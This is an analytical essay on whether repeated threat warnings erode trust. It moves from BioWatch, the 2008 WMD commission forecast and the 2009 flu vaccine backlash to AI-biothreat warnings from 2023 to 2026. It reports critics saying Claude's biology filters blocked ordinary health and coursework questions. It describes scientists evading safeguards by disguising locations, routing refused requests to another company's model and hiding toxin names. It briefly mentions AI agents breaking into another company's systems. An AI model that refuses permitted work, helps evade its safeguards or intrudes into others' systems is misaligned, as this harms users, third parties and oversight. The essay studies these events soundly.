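BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2003, samples the air in American cities for dangerous germs. Between 2003 and 2014 it gave 149 false alarms, about one a month. Most were for the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, and scientists familiar with the system said harmless related bacteria had probably triggered them. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that health officials decided to disregard the alerts, sometimes after hours of tense discussion.

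Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positives" because the sensors had detected something real in the air, even if it was harmless. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that CDC scientists used the term for all 149. A sensor that detects a harmless relative of a dangerous germ may be working as designed, but a mayor deciding whether to close a railway station needs to know whether there has been an attack.

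BioWatch's ability to catch a real attack is also in doubt. Homeland Security said the system could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO concluded that the department had never set the performance requirements needed to interpret its own tests, and so lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said officials needed to know an alert was "not crying wolf", and that the department could not credibly assure them of this (WRVO, 2015). The department had hoped an automated version would cut detection time to six hours, but cancelled it in April 2014 after deciding the benefits did not justify the cost. According to a National Academies account of the reviews, GAO studied the technology and did not evaluate how officials decide to declare an alert.

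That decision process is what matters for premise 5, and the little evidence about it goes against a simple cry-wolf effect. Health officials still held hours of tense discussion after a hundred or more mistaken alarms, which they would not have needed if they had simply stopped listening. They could gather more information before acting, and the chance to check had also kept Manzey and colleagues' students from giving up on unreliable alarms. But nobody knows whether the officials would recognise a real attack, because BioWatch has never had one to detect.

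### A forecast with a deadline and an escape clause

In December 2008, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published an unusually definite warning that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission expected a biological weapon rather than a nuclear one. It repeated the forecast, including the condition, in January 2010 (Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

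Most listeners probably heard the forecast without its condition. At the launch, Graham told reporters that such an attack was more likely than not, in remarks that Kelemen (2008) broadcast. *Bipartisan Commission Warns Of Biological Attack By 2013* (Office of Senator Wicker, 2008), a newsletter for voters in Mississippi, also left out the condition. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted hundreds of news reports that led with the forecast. It complained that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it had reached the figure, apart from saying that it had talked to many experts. The public therefore could not check the reasoning. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, also criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association.

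No terrorist attack of the kind the commission described had taken place when the deadline passed, though this depends on how one judges an incident in April 2013. Someone posted letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama and to Senator Wicker, whose office had passed on the forecast. American law can treat a toxin as a weapon of mass destruction. But the commission had said that it was concerned only with biological and nuclear weapons because they could kill the most people (quoted in The Register, 2008), and a few poisoned letters do not fit that description. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) describe the use of biological weapons by terrorists and other violent groups to date as basic, such as a cult's contamination of salad bars with salmonella.

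The condition makes the forecast much harder to score. The commission predicted an attack only if the world failed to act decisively, and the forecast itself included no test for decisive action. After five years without an attack, the commission's defenders can say that governments improved their defences and averted the harm, while critics can say that governments did little and the commission was wrong.

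A rough calculation shows how much the escape clause protects the commission's credibility. Suppose that "more likely than not" means a 60% chance of an attack, that the chance was 5% if the commission was wrong, and that a listener begins 50% confident in the commission. If the listener ignores the condition, the quiet period should cut that confidence to 30%. If the listener thinks it equally likely that governments did or did not do enough to lower the chance to 5%, confidence should fall only to about 42%. The commission could still lose some credibility, and its forecast was far more exposed to such a loss than a statement that terrorists "could" use such a weapon.

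Evidence that the old forecast weakened the next warning is harder to find. Governments did not dismiss AI companies and scientists when they began warning about biological weapons in 2023, ten years after the forecast's deadline. Lentzos and colleagues note that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, repeated the concern, and that President Biden ordered a study of the danger. Either officials had forgotten the old forecast, or they did not hold it against different people warning about a different technology.

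### The 2009 flu pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic on 11 June 2009 and declared it over on 10 August 2010. By then, according to *Factors Affecting Acceptance and Intention to Receive Pandemic Influenza A H1N1 Vaccine*, 214 countries had confirmed cases, including 18,449 deaths. That count leaves out everyone who died without a laboratory test. Outsiders could see that the pandemic was real, but it was much milder than health authorities had prepared for, and many countries had large amounts of vaccine left over. Politicians, scientists and journalists accused the WHO of conflicts of interest, and some commentators suggested that someone had engineered the outbreak to sell vaccine.

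Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012), in *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, give some of the best evidence that trust fell. They surveyed the same 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and spring 2010, asking how far they trusted eight institutions to deal with influenza. Trust in seven of them fell, most of all in the WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. In the second survey, half of the participants were asked about H1N1 and half about H5N1, or bird flu, and trust did not differ between the two groups. The loss therefore extended beyond H1N1, which had been milder than expected, and this supports the worry that a mild event can undermine warnings about other diseases. However, the survey had no comparison group, and a large majority of respondents also worried that the vaccine might have unknown or problematic side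 effects.

*Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) uses pharmacy records from a representative sample of about 800,000 people with national health insurance to measure how many in high-risk groups collected the ordinary seasonal flu vaccine. Uptake rose in the pandemic season and dropped sharply the following winter. The last column combines the two changes.

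| Group | Pandemic season, 2009/10 | Next season, 2010/11 | Net change since 2008/09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | +5% | −12% | −8% |
| Under 65 with diabetes | +6% | −19% | −14% |
| Under 65 with respiratory disease | +9% | −25% | −18% |
| Under 65 with coronary heart disease | +9% | −13% | −5% |

Part of the drop was the end of a temporary rise, but uptake also fell below its pre-pandemic level. It did not recover in later years except where the rules changed, and among older people it kept falling by about 2% a season. Verger and colleagues describe a long crisis of confidence that began with the 2009 vaccination campaign. Of these cases, this one provides the strongest evidence that an alarm people considered exaggerated reduced compliance with later advice.

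It is still uncertain how much of the damage came from the exaggeration. The campaign was unpopular in France, where a December 2009 survey in *The 2009 pandemic H1N1 influenza vaccination in France* found that only 7.5% of people had received the pandemic vaccine. *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability* reports that coverage on newspaper websites followed each paper's political leaning, and that people deeply distrusted politicians but not doctors. *Predictors of influenza vaccine uptake* reports that people in Britain who refused the vaccine believed there was too much fuss, but also doubted its safety and thought healthy people did not need it. Seasonal vaccination also fell in the Netherlands, Spain and Canada in these years, perhaps partly because of disputes over whether the vaccine worked.

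In 2009 and 2010, the Israeli government asked people to collect gas masks in case of a chemical attack and to get the H1N1 vaccine. *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies* (Velan, Boyko and colleagues, 2013) reports moderate compliance with the gas mask request and very low compliance with the vaccine request, which also caused a public dispute. The chemical attack was the more speculative danger, since the flu had already arrived. People seem to have objected to the vaccine itself more than to being warned. This makes it only a rough comparison for AI-biothreat warnings, because a legislator asked to regulate DNA orders doesn't have to accept a risk to their own body.

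Making vaccination easier also had a large effect. In 2011 and 2013 French authorities extended their recommendations to more patients. Uptake rose by 40% and 42% among people with coronary heart disease or chronic liver disease, who also began to receive vouchers for free vaccine. The new recommendations made no measurable difference among stroke patients and people with neuromuscular diseases, who had already been getting vouchers. At least in the groups that had just started receiving them, free vouchers could raise uptake by more than it had fallen after 2009.

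Bangerter and colleagues feared that the most serious effect would come later, when people ignored advice during another outbreak. COVID-19 arrived a decade after the 2009 flu pandemic, and it is hard to separate the effect of memories of 2009 on its slow early handling from the effect of other changes in between. In France, for example, the government had let its stock of protective masks run down by 2020, and critics blamed the ridicule that ministers had faced over unused flu vaccine. But the government had also passed much of the duty to stockpile masks to employers and hospitals, which saved money and so might have happened without the ridicule.

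## AI-biothreat warnings since 2023 and what outsiders could check

Some older warnings were eventually tested, as when search teams found no biological weapons in Iraq. Warnings about AI and biological weapons have rarely had such a definite test. Premises 1 and 2 of the critics' argument are that these warnings keep recurring and that outsiders cannot check them. The record since 2023 is now long enough to test both premises.

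### Two warnings in 2023

The public knows of Rocco Casagrande's test-tube demonstration only from later accounts. The chat that gave him the recipe and the officials' opinion of it stayed private.

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said chatbots at the time could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply all the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large attacks. He described six months of testing with biosecurity experts but did not publish the questions or the answers.

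Casagrande's consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing Claude for Anthropic, so the two warnings were probably based largely on the same work. Anyone who counted them as independent would have overestimated the evidence.

Amodei's forecast is unusual because it included dates, from mid-2025 to mid-2026. He was predicting what models would be able to do, so the test is whether models from those years could supply what an attacker lacked. Several groups have since tried to find out.

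### Precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, the third level on its own scale of safeguards. The new measures included filters against questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. A model reaches the threshold for this level if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had reached that threshold. It called the step "precautionary and provisional", in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, and said it could no longer confidently rule out the danger because the model had scored better on the company's tests.

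OpenAI made a similar announcement two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this model could do so and was applying the rating as a precaution.

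Both companies published summaries of their tests but withheld the hazardous questions and answers. Each named a threshold, but neither said its model had crossed it.

### "We cannot rule it out" and "this happened"

A company that says it cannot rule out a danger gives listeners little idea of how likely that danger is. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a company will rule out the danger only when it puts the chance below 5%. Listeners then know only that its estimate is at least 5%, which could mean 6% or 90%. Weak testing also makes the statement easier to issue, because a company that ran no tests could never rule anything out. An outsider could prove the statement false only by showing that the company's own results had already ruled out the danger, and the company holds those results.

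When a company says that someone sent its chatbot a certain request, the claim is already true or false. Other people, such as the user, the user's employer or another company that handled the traffic, may hold records that could prove a false claim wrong. But if the company withholds the names and dates, most outsiders cannot check it. Even a true account may reveal little about how great the danger is, because a request for help shows what someone wanted, not how useful the help was.

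Before 2026 the companies mostly issued warnings of the "cannot rule out" kind. Since then they and others have begun to describe events.

### Chat transcripts and a system card

In April 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation based on conversations with chatbots. According to SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026), a small group of biosecurity experts who test products for AI companies said that several widely available chatbots had given them detailed advice relevant to biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others that he felt were too dangerous to share, Dance writes in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Dance adds that Esvelt is known in his field as "something of a Cassandra".

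The transcripts are good evidence that the chatbots answered, but poor evidence of uplift. Readers without training cannot judge whether the answers were correct, and printing enough detail for specialists to judge them would create the hazard that Esvelt wanted to avoid. The experts also knew what to ask and which replies were worth keeping. The investigation had no group of novices trying the same thing with a search engine, so it cannot show how much the chatbots added.

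Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the models' tests and risks. It stated outright that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning skilled and well-funded groups, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The general public has no access to Mythos 5, with or without safeguards, so few outsiders could test the claim.

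Outsiders could test the filters on Fable 5 because Anthropic released the model. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the filters at launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence of its models' competence in biology. Users could thus see what the filters blocked, but not why Anthropic thought the blocking was necessary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends caution by arguing that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. For instance, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

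### The five cases of September 2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic went from reporting test results to reporting actual use of its models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of hacking, fraud, surveillance and other abuse of Claude, and its section on biology describes five cases. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

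The first case began in May, when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform hid their locations, and its developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, so Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond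 a proposal.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models kept the researcher on two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help those two gave was limited and mostly clerical. Anthropic still thought the plans showed that a laboratory was developing the know-how and materials for more dangerous viruses.

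The third case came from a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The other two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising the molecules, with the stated goal of finding new painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Claude's filters hardly interfered with either because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from working on new compounds.

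Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, their countries and the specific agents and techniques, except for the virus in the chikungunya case. It did so partly to protect the people involved, a different reason from the usual worry about information hazards. They were working scientists, it wrote, and "We do not assert that they intended harm"; identifying them could put them in danger. This secrecy protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents them from answering, for example by explaining that the chikungunya project was vaccine research, if that was its purpose.

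Anthropic presented the cases as evidence of significant research with both peaceful and military uses, linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely get around its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya project into a weapon. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of which it called ordinary civilian science.

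Press accounts blurred some of these limits. Scripps News carried a CNN story that described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the five cases showed what the models could do but not that anyone would use them for weapons. Anthropic had written that about its laboratory evaluations, not the cases, which it published because evaluations could not show what people do with a model.

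Anthropic wrote in September that its 2025 tests had clearly shown Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In 2025, it had said it could not rule out that the same model would help novices recreate known weapons. The two statements are compatible because the first is about experts and the second is about novices, but someone who remembers only that Anthropic once warned about Opus 4 could easily take the September statement for a retraction.

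Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former officials reviewed the document before its release. Andrew Weber was the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, and the microbiologist Susan Monarez briefly led the CDC. Volz does not say whether they saw the conversations behind the document. Monarez said the findings were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building pathogens. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, though Anthropic had not claimed that the scientists were weapons developers. Weber may have drawn on his own knowledge of state programmes or assumed the worst, and readers cannot tell which.

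### What scientists made of the cases

Outside scientists disagreed about whether the research was suspicious. Gregory Koblentz, who had said that nobody could determine its connection to a weapons programme, gave his reasons to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. All the pathogens involved already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. The involvement of a military institute proves little, because the American armed forces also fund research on infectious diseases that could harm their troops. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many if not all of the experiments were basic research, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He argued that researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, and that this does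 not mean they are designing a more dangerous virus.

Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, replied that such assessments ignore the concealment. In all five cases, he wrote, the researchers tried to hide their identity and get around the guardrails, which conscientious scientists doing basic research would be unlikely to do. Koblentz agreed that this could point to a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. It could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. An expert in AI and biosecurity who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the researchers could be legitimate and want the help their American and European colleagues already get.

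By Bayes' rule, a sign of concealment is evidence of a weapons programme only if it is likelier to come from one than from ordinary science. Any scientist in a blocked country must disguise their location to use Claude, whether they are making a vaccine or a weapon, so the disguise is almost no evidence of a weapons programme. Sending refused requests to another company's model is only slightly stronger evidence, since a frustrated vaccine researcher would do the same. The instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports is stronger evidence, because the location was already disguised and access to Claude did not require vagueness. Even so, scientists may leave such details out of a document for commercial reasons or because an employer demands it.

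The five cases show that capable scientists want these models enough to evade the rules, but not how much closer the models brought anyone to a weapon. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no example from Anthropic that the researchers could not have achieved without AI, though he thought AI put such protocols within reach of more people. Anthropic's own estimate for the bird flu case is consistent with his view.

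Some doubts go beyond the five cases. In El Destape's *¿La IA puede crear armas biológicas?*, David Bellamy, an AI researcher, repeats the familiar objection about technical skill and adds that materials and equipment are also obstacles. The geneticist François Belloux argues that biological weapons are hard to aim and awkward to handle, so people who want to kill have better options. In the War on the Rocks article, the researcher takes a position in between, arguing that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways but cannot invent a virus from nothing or produce one without the biological supply chain.

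### Studies that outsiders can read

The published research on uplift began with null results. In a RAND study published in January 2024, small teams played attackers and spent up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study had few teams, tested models from 2023 and stopped at planning. It was evidence against claims that those models were already dangerous, but it did not test Amodei's warning, which was about models two to three years away.

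In December 2024 Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found that the studies were few, often speculative and not very transparent, and concluded that current language models and biological design tools posed no immediate risk. Because much of the evidence was immature, their review gave reason to doubt both confident warnings and confident reassurance.

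By 2026 the results on computer-based work had changed. In a study mentioned in a Hindustan Times article on AI and bioscience, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether language models' strong test scores translate into help for novices. They found that novices with language models answered biology problems that can be solved at a desk about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. This agrees with Anthropic's trial of written plans.

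The laboratory trial by Active Site, which Hong and colleagues published in 2026, had a different result. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with chatbots or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, as did five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). Success was so rare that even if chatbots had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

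Other figures from the trial point towards a small benefit. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best public experiment on the subject therefore rules out that a mid-2025 chatbot turned novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out that the chatbot more than doubled their chances on a task.

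Critics of the companies often attribute such results to a lack of hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a November 2026 summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. This makes the null result less reassuring about the future, because better models may well make fewer mistakes even if they do not teach hands-on skills.

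In December 2025 RAND also published a paper making the case for alarm, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. It argues that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that tacit knowledge is essential. As counterexamples it describes people without formal training who carried out difficult technical projects, and it reports that models available in 2024 could describe the important steps of a dangerous procedure. The argument is weakest when it infers what a reader can do from what a model can describe. Active Site tested that inference with newer models than the paper had examined, and the novices gained little. The trial recruited only novices, so it did not test the paper's other claim, that assessments overlook help to people who already have skills.

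There is less public evidence about skilled users, and most of it concerns what AI can design. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped to compose complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. Other laboratories can try to repeat that result, but it shows what specialists can do with specialised models, not that a general chatbot would help them build a weapon. Expert opinion is less cautious than this evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Amodei's 2023 forecast used the same interval. Critics can fairly complain that the horizon is still two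 to three years away, although the people surveyed are not responsible for his forecast.

### Eight warnings compared

The table lists eight prominent warnings, ending with Ken McCallum's in October 2026. The last column gives later events, which the warnings did not necessarily cause.

| Warning | Claim | What outsiders could see | What stayed private | Date or threshold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
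| Casagrande, 2023 | A chatbot gave him the recipe for a pandemic agent | Later accounts of the briefing | The chat and the officials' assessment | Neither | President Biden ordered a study of AI and biological risk |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI will supply all the missing steps | His testimony | Test questions and answers | Two to three years | The 2025 trial found no significant help for novices |
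| Anthropic, May 2025 | Cannot rule out uplift from Opus 4 for people with basic training | Test summaries and new safeguards | Hazardous test material | Threshold, not declared crossed | Stricter safeguards on later models |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent rated "High" as a precaution | Test summaries and new safeguards | Hazardous test material | Threshold, no definitive evidence of crossing | The same rating for a version of GPT-5 |
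| Esvelt and others, April 2026 | Chatbots gave detailed advice on weapons | Selected chats | Chats that Esvelt thought too dangerous | Neither | An analysis of the 2025 trial found that chatbots often gave wrong advice |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mythos 5 without safeguards can help well-resourced groups | System card and Fable 5's filters | Hazardous test material and the unrestricted model | Threshold for novel weapons, declared not crossed | Washington suspended foreign access to Fable 5 for a time |
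| Anthropic, September 2026 | Scientists evaded controls to do research that could support weapons | Summaries of five cases | Names, countries and techniques | Neither | Scientists disagreed about what the cases meant |
| McCallum, October 2026 | AI could make biological weapons more dangerous or easier to create | Press accounts | Any intelligence behind it | Neither | No public event that could test it |

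Premise 1 holds, with a qualification. The warnings are frequent and have become more so, with half of the eight dating from 2026. But they concern different threats, from novices and well-funded groups to chatbots that answer too freely and scientists who evade access rules. Four of the eight come from Anthropic or its chief executive.

Premise 2 holds for the details of the warnings. The public could not inspect all the evidence for any of the eight, and for most it saw only a summary. The general question of whether AI helps people with biology has been much easier to check, as Active Site and Zhang and colleagues have shown without publishing harmful instructions.

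Outside evidence confirms parts of the warnings. Reporters had transcripts in which chatbots gave the advice that Esvelt and his colleagues described, though that advice may not have been useful. Independent evidence now also supports the finding behind Anthropic's 2025 precautions, that chatbots greatly improve novices' performance on written tasks.

No outside evidence has flatly contradicted a warning, though Amodei's forecast comes closest to being contradicted. At the start of the period he forecast, chatbots gave novices no significant help in the laboratory, and by the end his own company claimed substantial help only for well-resourced groups. The public record does not show that AI supplied all the missing pieces to many more people. Because he warned only of a risk and put no number on it, nobody can say how wrong he was.

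The 2025 ratings remain accurate as statements of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty persists because the trial could not exclude a moderate effect and tested no model from 2026. A larger trial with current models could narrow the range of possible effects, and a trial with trained biologists could test the claim about well-resourced groups. Such trials could not establish the purpose of the five research projects or the basis of McCallum's warning. Only the institutions' own records or a government's intelligence could do that, and by late November 2026 no government appeared to have published any.

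## How journalists and policymakers have responded

When Anthropic published its five cases in September 2026, reporters and legislators had to decide how seriously to take them without proof of what the research was for. Under premises 4 and 5, such people come to trust the warners less and then respond more weakly to a later warning. Experiments on students and surveys of people in tornado-prone areas can only suggest how reporters and legislators behave.

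### How professional listeners differ from residents

Someone who hears a tornado siren usually has one source of warning and a few minutes to act. A congressional aide hears from companies, scientists, think tanks and intelligence agencies over several years and can compare what they say, which should make the aide harder to mislead if those sources are independent. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a demonstration that Kevin Esvelt prepared for the White House in 2023. He asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen, put the unassembled components in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a meeting. This appears to be the same demonstration that Rocco Casagrande gave, so an official who later heard from both men probably had only one piece of evidence.

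Officials can also ask for more information than the public gets. Anthropic did not publicly name the institutions in its five cases, but Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that it shared all its findings with government authorities. If those findings included the names, some officials could compare them with their own intelligence, and so may be able to check the warning. A legislator without that access can ask the officials, but then has to trust both them and the company.

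Reporters' and politicians' public actions are weaker evidence of what they believe than a student's click on an alarm button in an experiment, because reporters answer to editors and politicians to voters. A reporter can give a frightening claim a prominent place while privately doubting it, since a sentence that begins "Anthropic says" can be accurate even if the claim is false. A politician can repeat a doubtful warning because it supports a bill, or avoid a convincing one because it offends a donor.

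In their book *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto examine why officials notice and accept some warnings of violent conflict but ignore or disbelieve others. They compare how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They give weight to the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the warner and the recipient, and dispute the usual explanation that decision-makers were unreceptive or lacked political will.

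An official has to notice a warning, believe it, rank it above other problems and then act. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of officials notice a warning, 60% of those believe it, 20% of the believers make it a priority, and half of those manage to act. About 5% of all officials then do so. If lost trust cuts belief from 60% to 30%, the share who act falls to about 3%. It falls by the same amount if belief stays at 60% but a budget crisis halves the share of believers who make the warning a priority. The number of officials who acted therefore doesn't show whether lost trust or the budget crisis caused the fall, and premise 5 is about only one of these causes.

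Violence broke out in all four of the book's cases, so it covers only warnings that proved right and cannot show how officials treat a warner whose previous alarms came to nothing. It does suggest that officials' trust depends on their relationship with the particular warner. An official who has stopped believing an AI company may still believe a former colleague at a weapons laboratory who says the same thing.

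### What the critics object to

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. He was describing how AI's critics, rather than he himself, reacted to predictions of catastrophe in general. Still, he was well placed to notice this reaction, and premise 3 predicts it, since people were apparently treating the absence of a disaster as a failed forecast.

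The biodefence analyst Al Mauroni comes closest to expressing warning fatigue. He begins *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* with "Here we go again" and complains that there is no end of articles about AI and home-made pandemics. But he still engages with the warnings, discussing two of those articles in detail, and his doubts are also about substance. He grants that an AI model could help with some of the work, but thinks that obtaining the right strain and spreading it effectively would remain large obstacles. He asks which existing terrorist groups have such ambitions, and why a disturbed loner would not simply buy a gun. In support, he cites Milton Leitenberg, who concluded in 2005 that studies of bioterrorism generally relied on spurious statistics and exaggerated consequences. AI companies cannot have caused that scepticism, which predates ChatGPT by seventeen years.

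Other critics question the warners' motives but disagree about what they are. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) reports the suspicion that AI companies advertise danger to justify their spending on data centres and their borrowing before they sell shares to the public. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. The virologist Angela Rasmussen made nearly the opposite charge, that AI companies are trying to evade regulation by getting people to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody scrutinises the safety of their products.

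Sacks and Rasmussen could both be right about different rules, since a company might welcome a licence that its rivals cannot get but fear liability for its own security failures. But a theory is hard to test if it can explain the same call for regulation as an attempt either to get it or to avoid it. Rasmussen also has to explain why Anthropic's chief executive was publicly asking for regulation in the same week.

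Kristian Andersen considered many of the experiments ordinary basic research. He fears, Honigsbaum reports, that a company can decide for itself which research is dangerous and "just shut it down". A scientist with that fear has a reason to resist the warning even if the company has never been wrong, because accepting it means letting the company decide which research is dangerous.

The companies have not always behaved as one would expect if their warnings were marketing. When *The New York Times* published the chats that Esvelt and other scientists had collected in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both played down the danger, according to Futurism's *Bug Tester*. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. A firm that wanted above all to make its product look dangerous could have welcomed the story. However, the transcripts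 showed safeguards failing, whereas the companies' own announcements usually present a danger together with the safeguard against it. Given this difference, the public could reasonably conclude that the companies care about the truth but also about who announces it.

These critics cite the difficulty of the laboratory work, the companies' interests and the power that comes with deciding what is dangerous. None says that Anthropic or OpenAI lost the critic's trust by issuing a biological warning that proved false. Rasmussen and Andersen could have raised the same objections to the first warning in 2023. ITIF's 2024 complaint that RAND had all but reversed its earlier tone is closer to premise 4, but it concerned a think tank that had itself published the study correcting the earlier impression. These critics have little trust in the companies, and there is little sign that repeated warnings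 lowered it.

### Who covered the September cases

Anthropic's September report received prominent coverage across the American political spectrum, which suggests that reporters had not tired of the subject. A Maryland talk-radio station carried Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026), and the progressive site Common Dreams covered the story on the same day. So did CBS News, *The New York Times* and CNN, in McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Abroad, the Turkish state broadcaster's *Anthropic'ten uyarı* (TRT Haber) included Anthropic's statement that it was not accusing the researchers of bad intentions.

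Timing probably helped. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days earlier with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and OpenAI was still facing questions about agents that had broken into another company's systems. Coverage of the five cases may therefore reflect interest in AI danger that week more than confidence in Anthropic. The report also contained new evidence. Volz observes that biological misuse had received less attention than cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI agents, partly because earlier examples came from research settings rather than the real world. Reporters seem to have responded to this change in the evidence, much as American newspapers did in 2006 when an alert accompanied a real plot against airliners.

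Reporters dealt with the missing evidence mainly by finding people to vouch for the warnings or doubt them. Volz does not say who chose the two former officials he quoted, or whether any other reviewer had reservations, which affects how much their endorsement is worth. The journal *Science* interviewed a wider range of people. According to Wain-Hobson, those with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. He also complains that few virologists spoke publicly. A reporter's choice of experts can therefore strongly influence how credible a warning looks.

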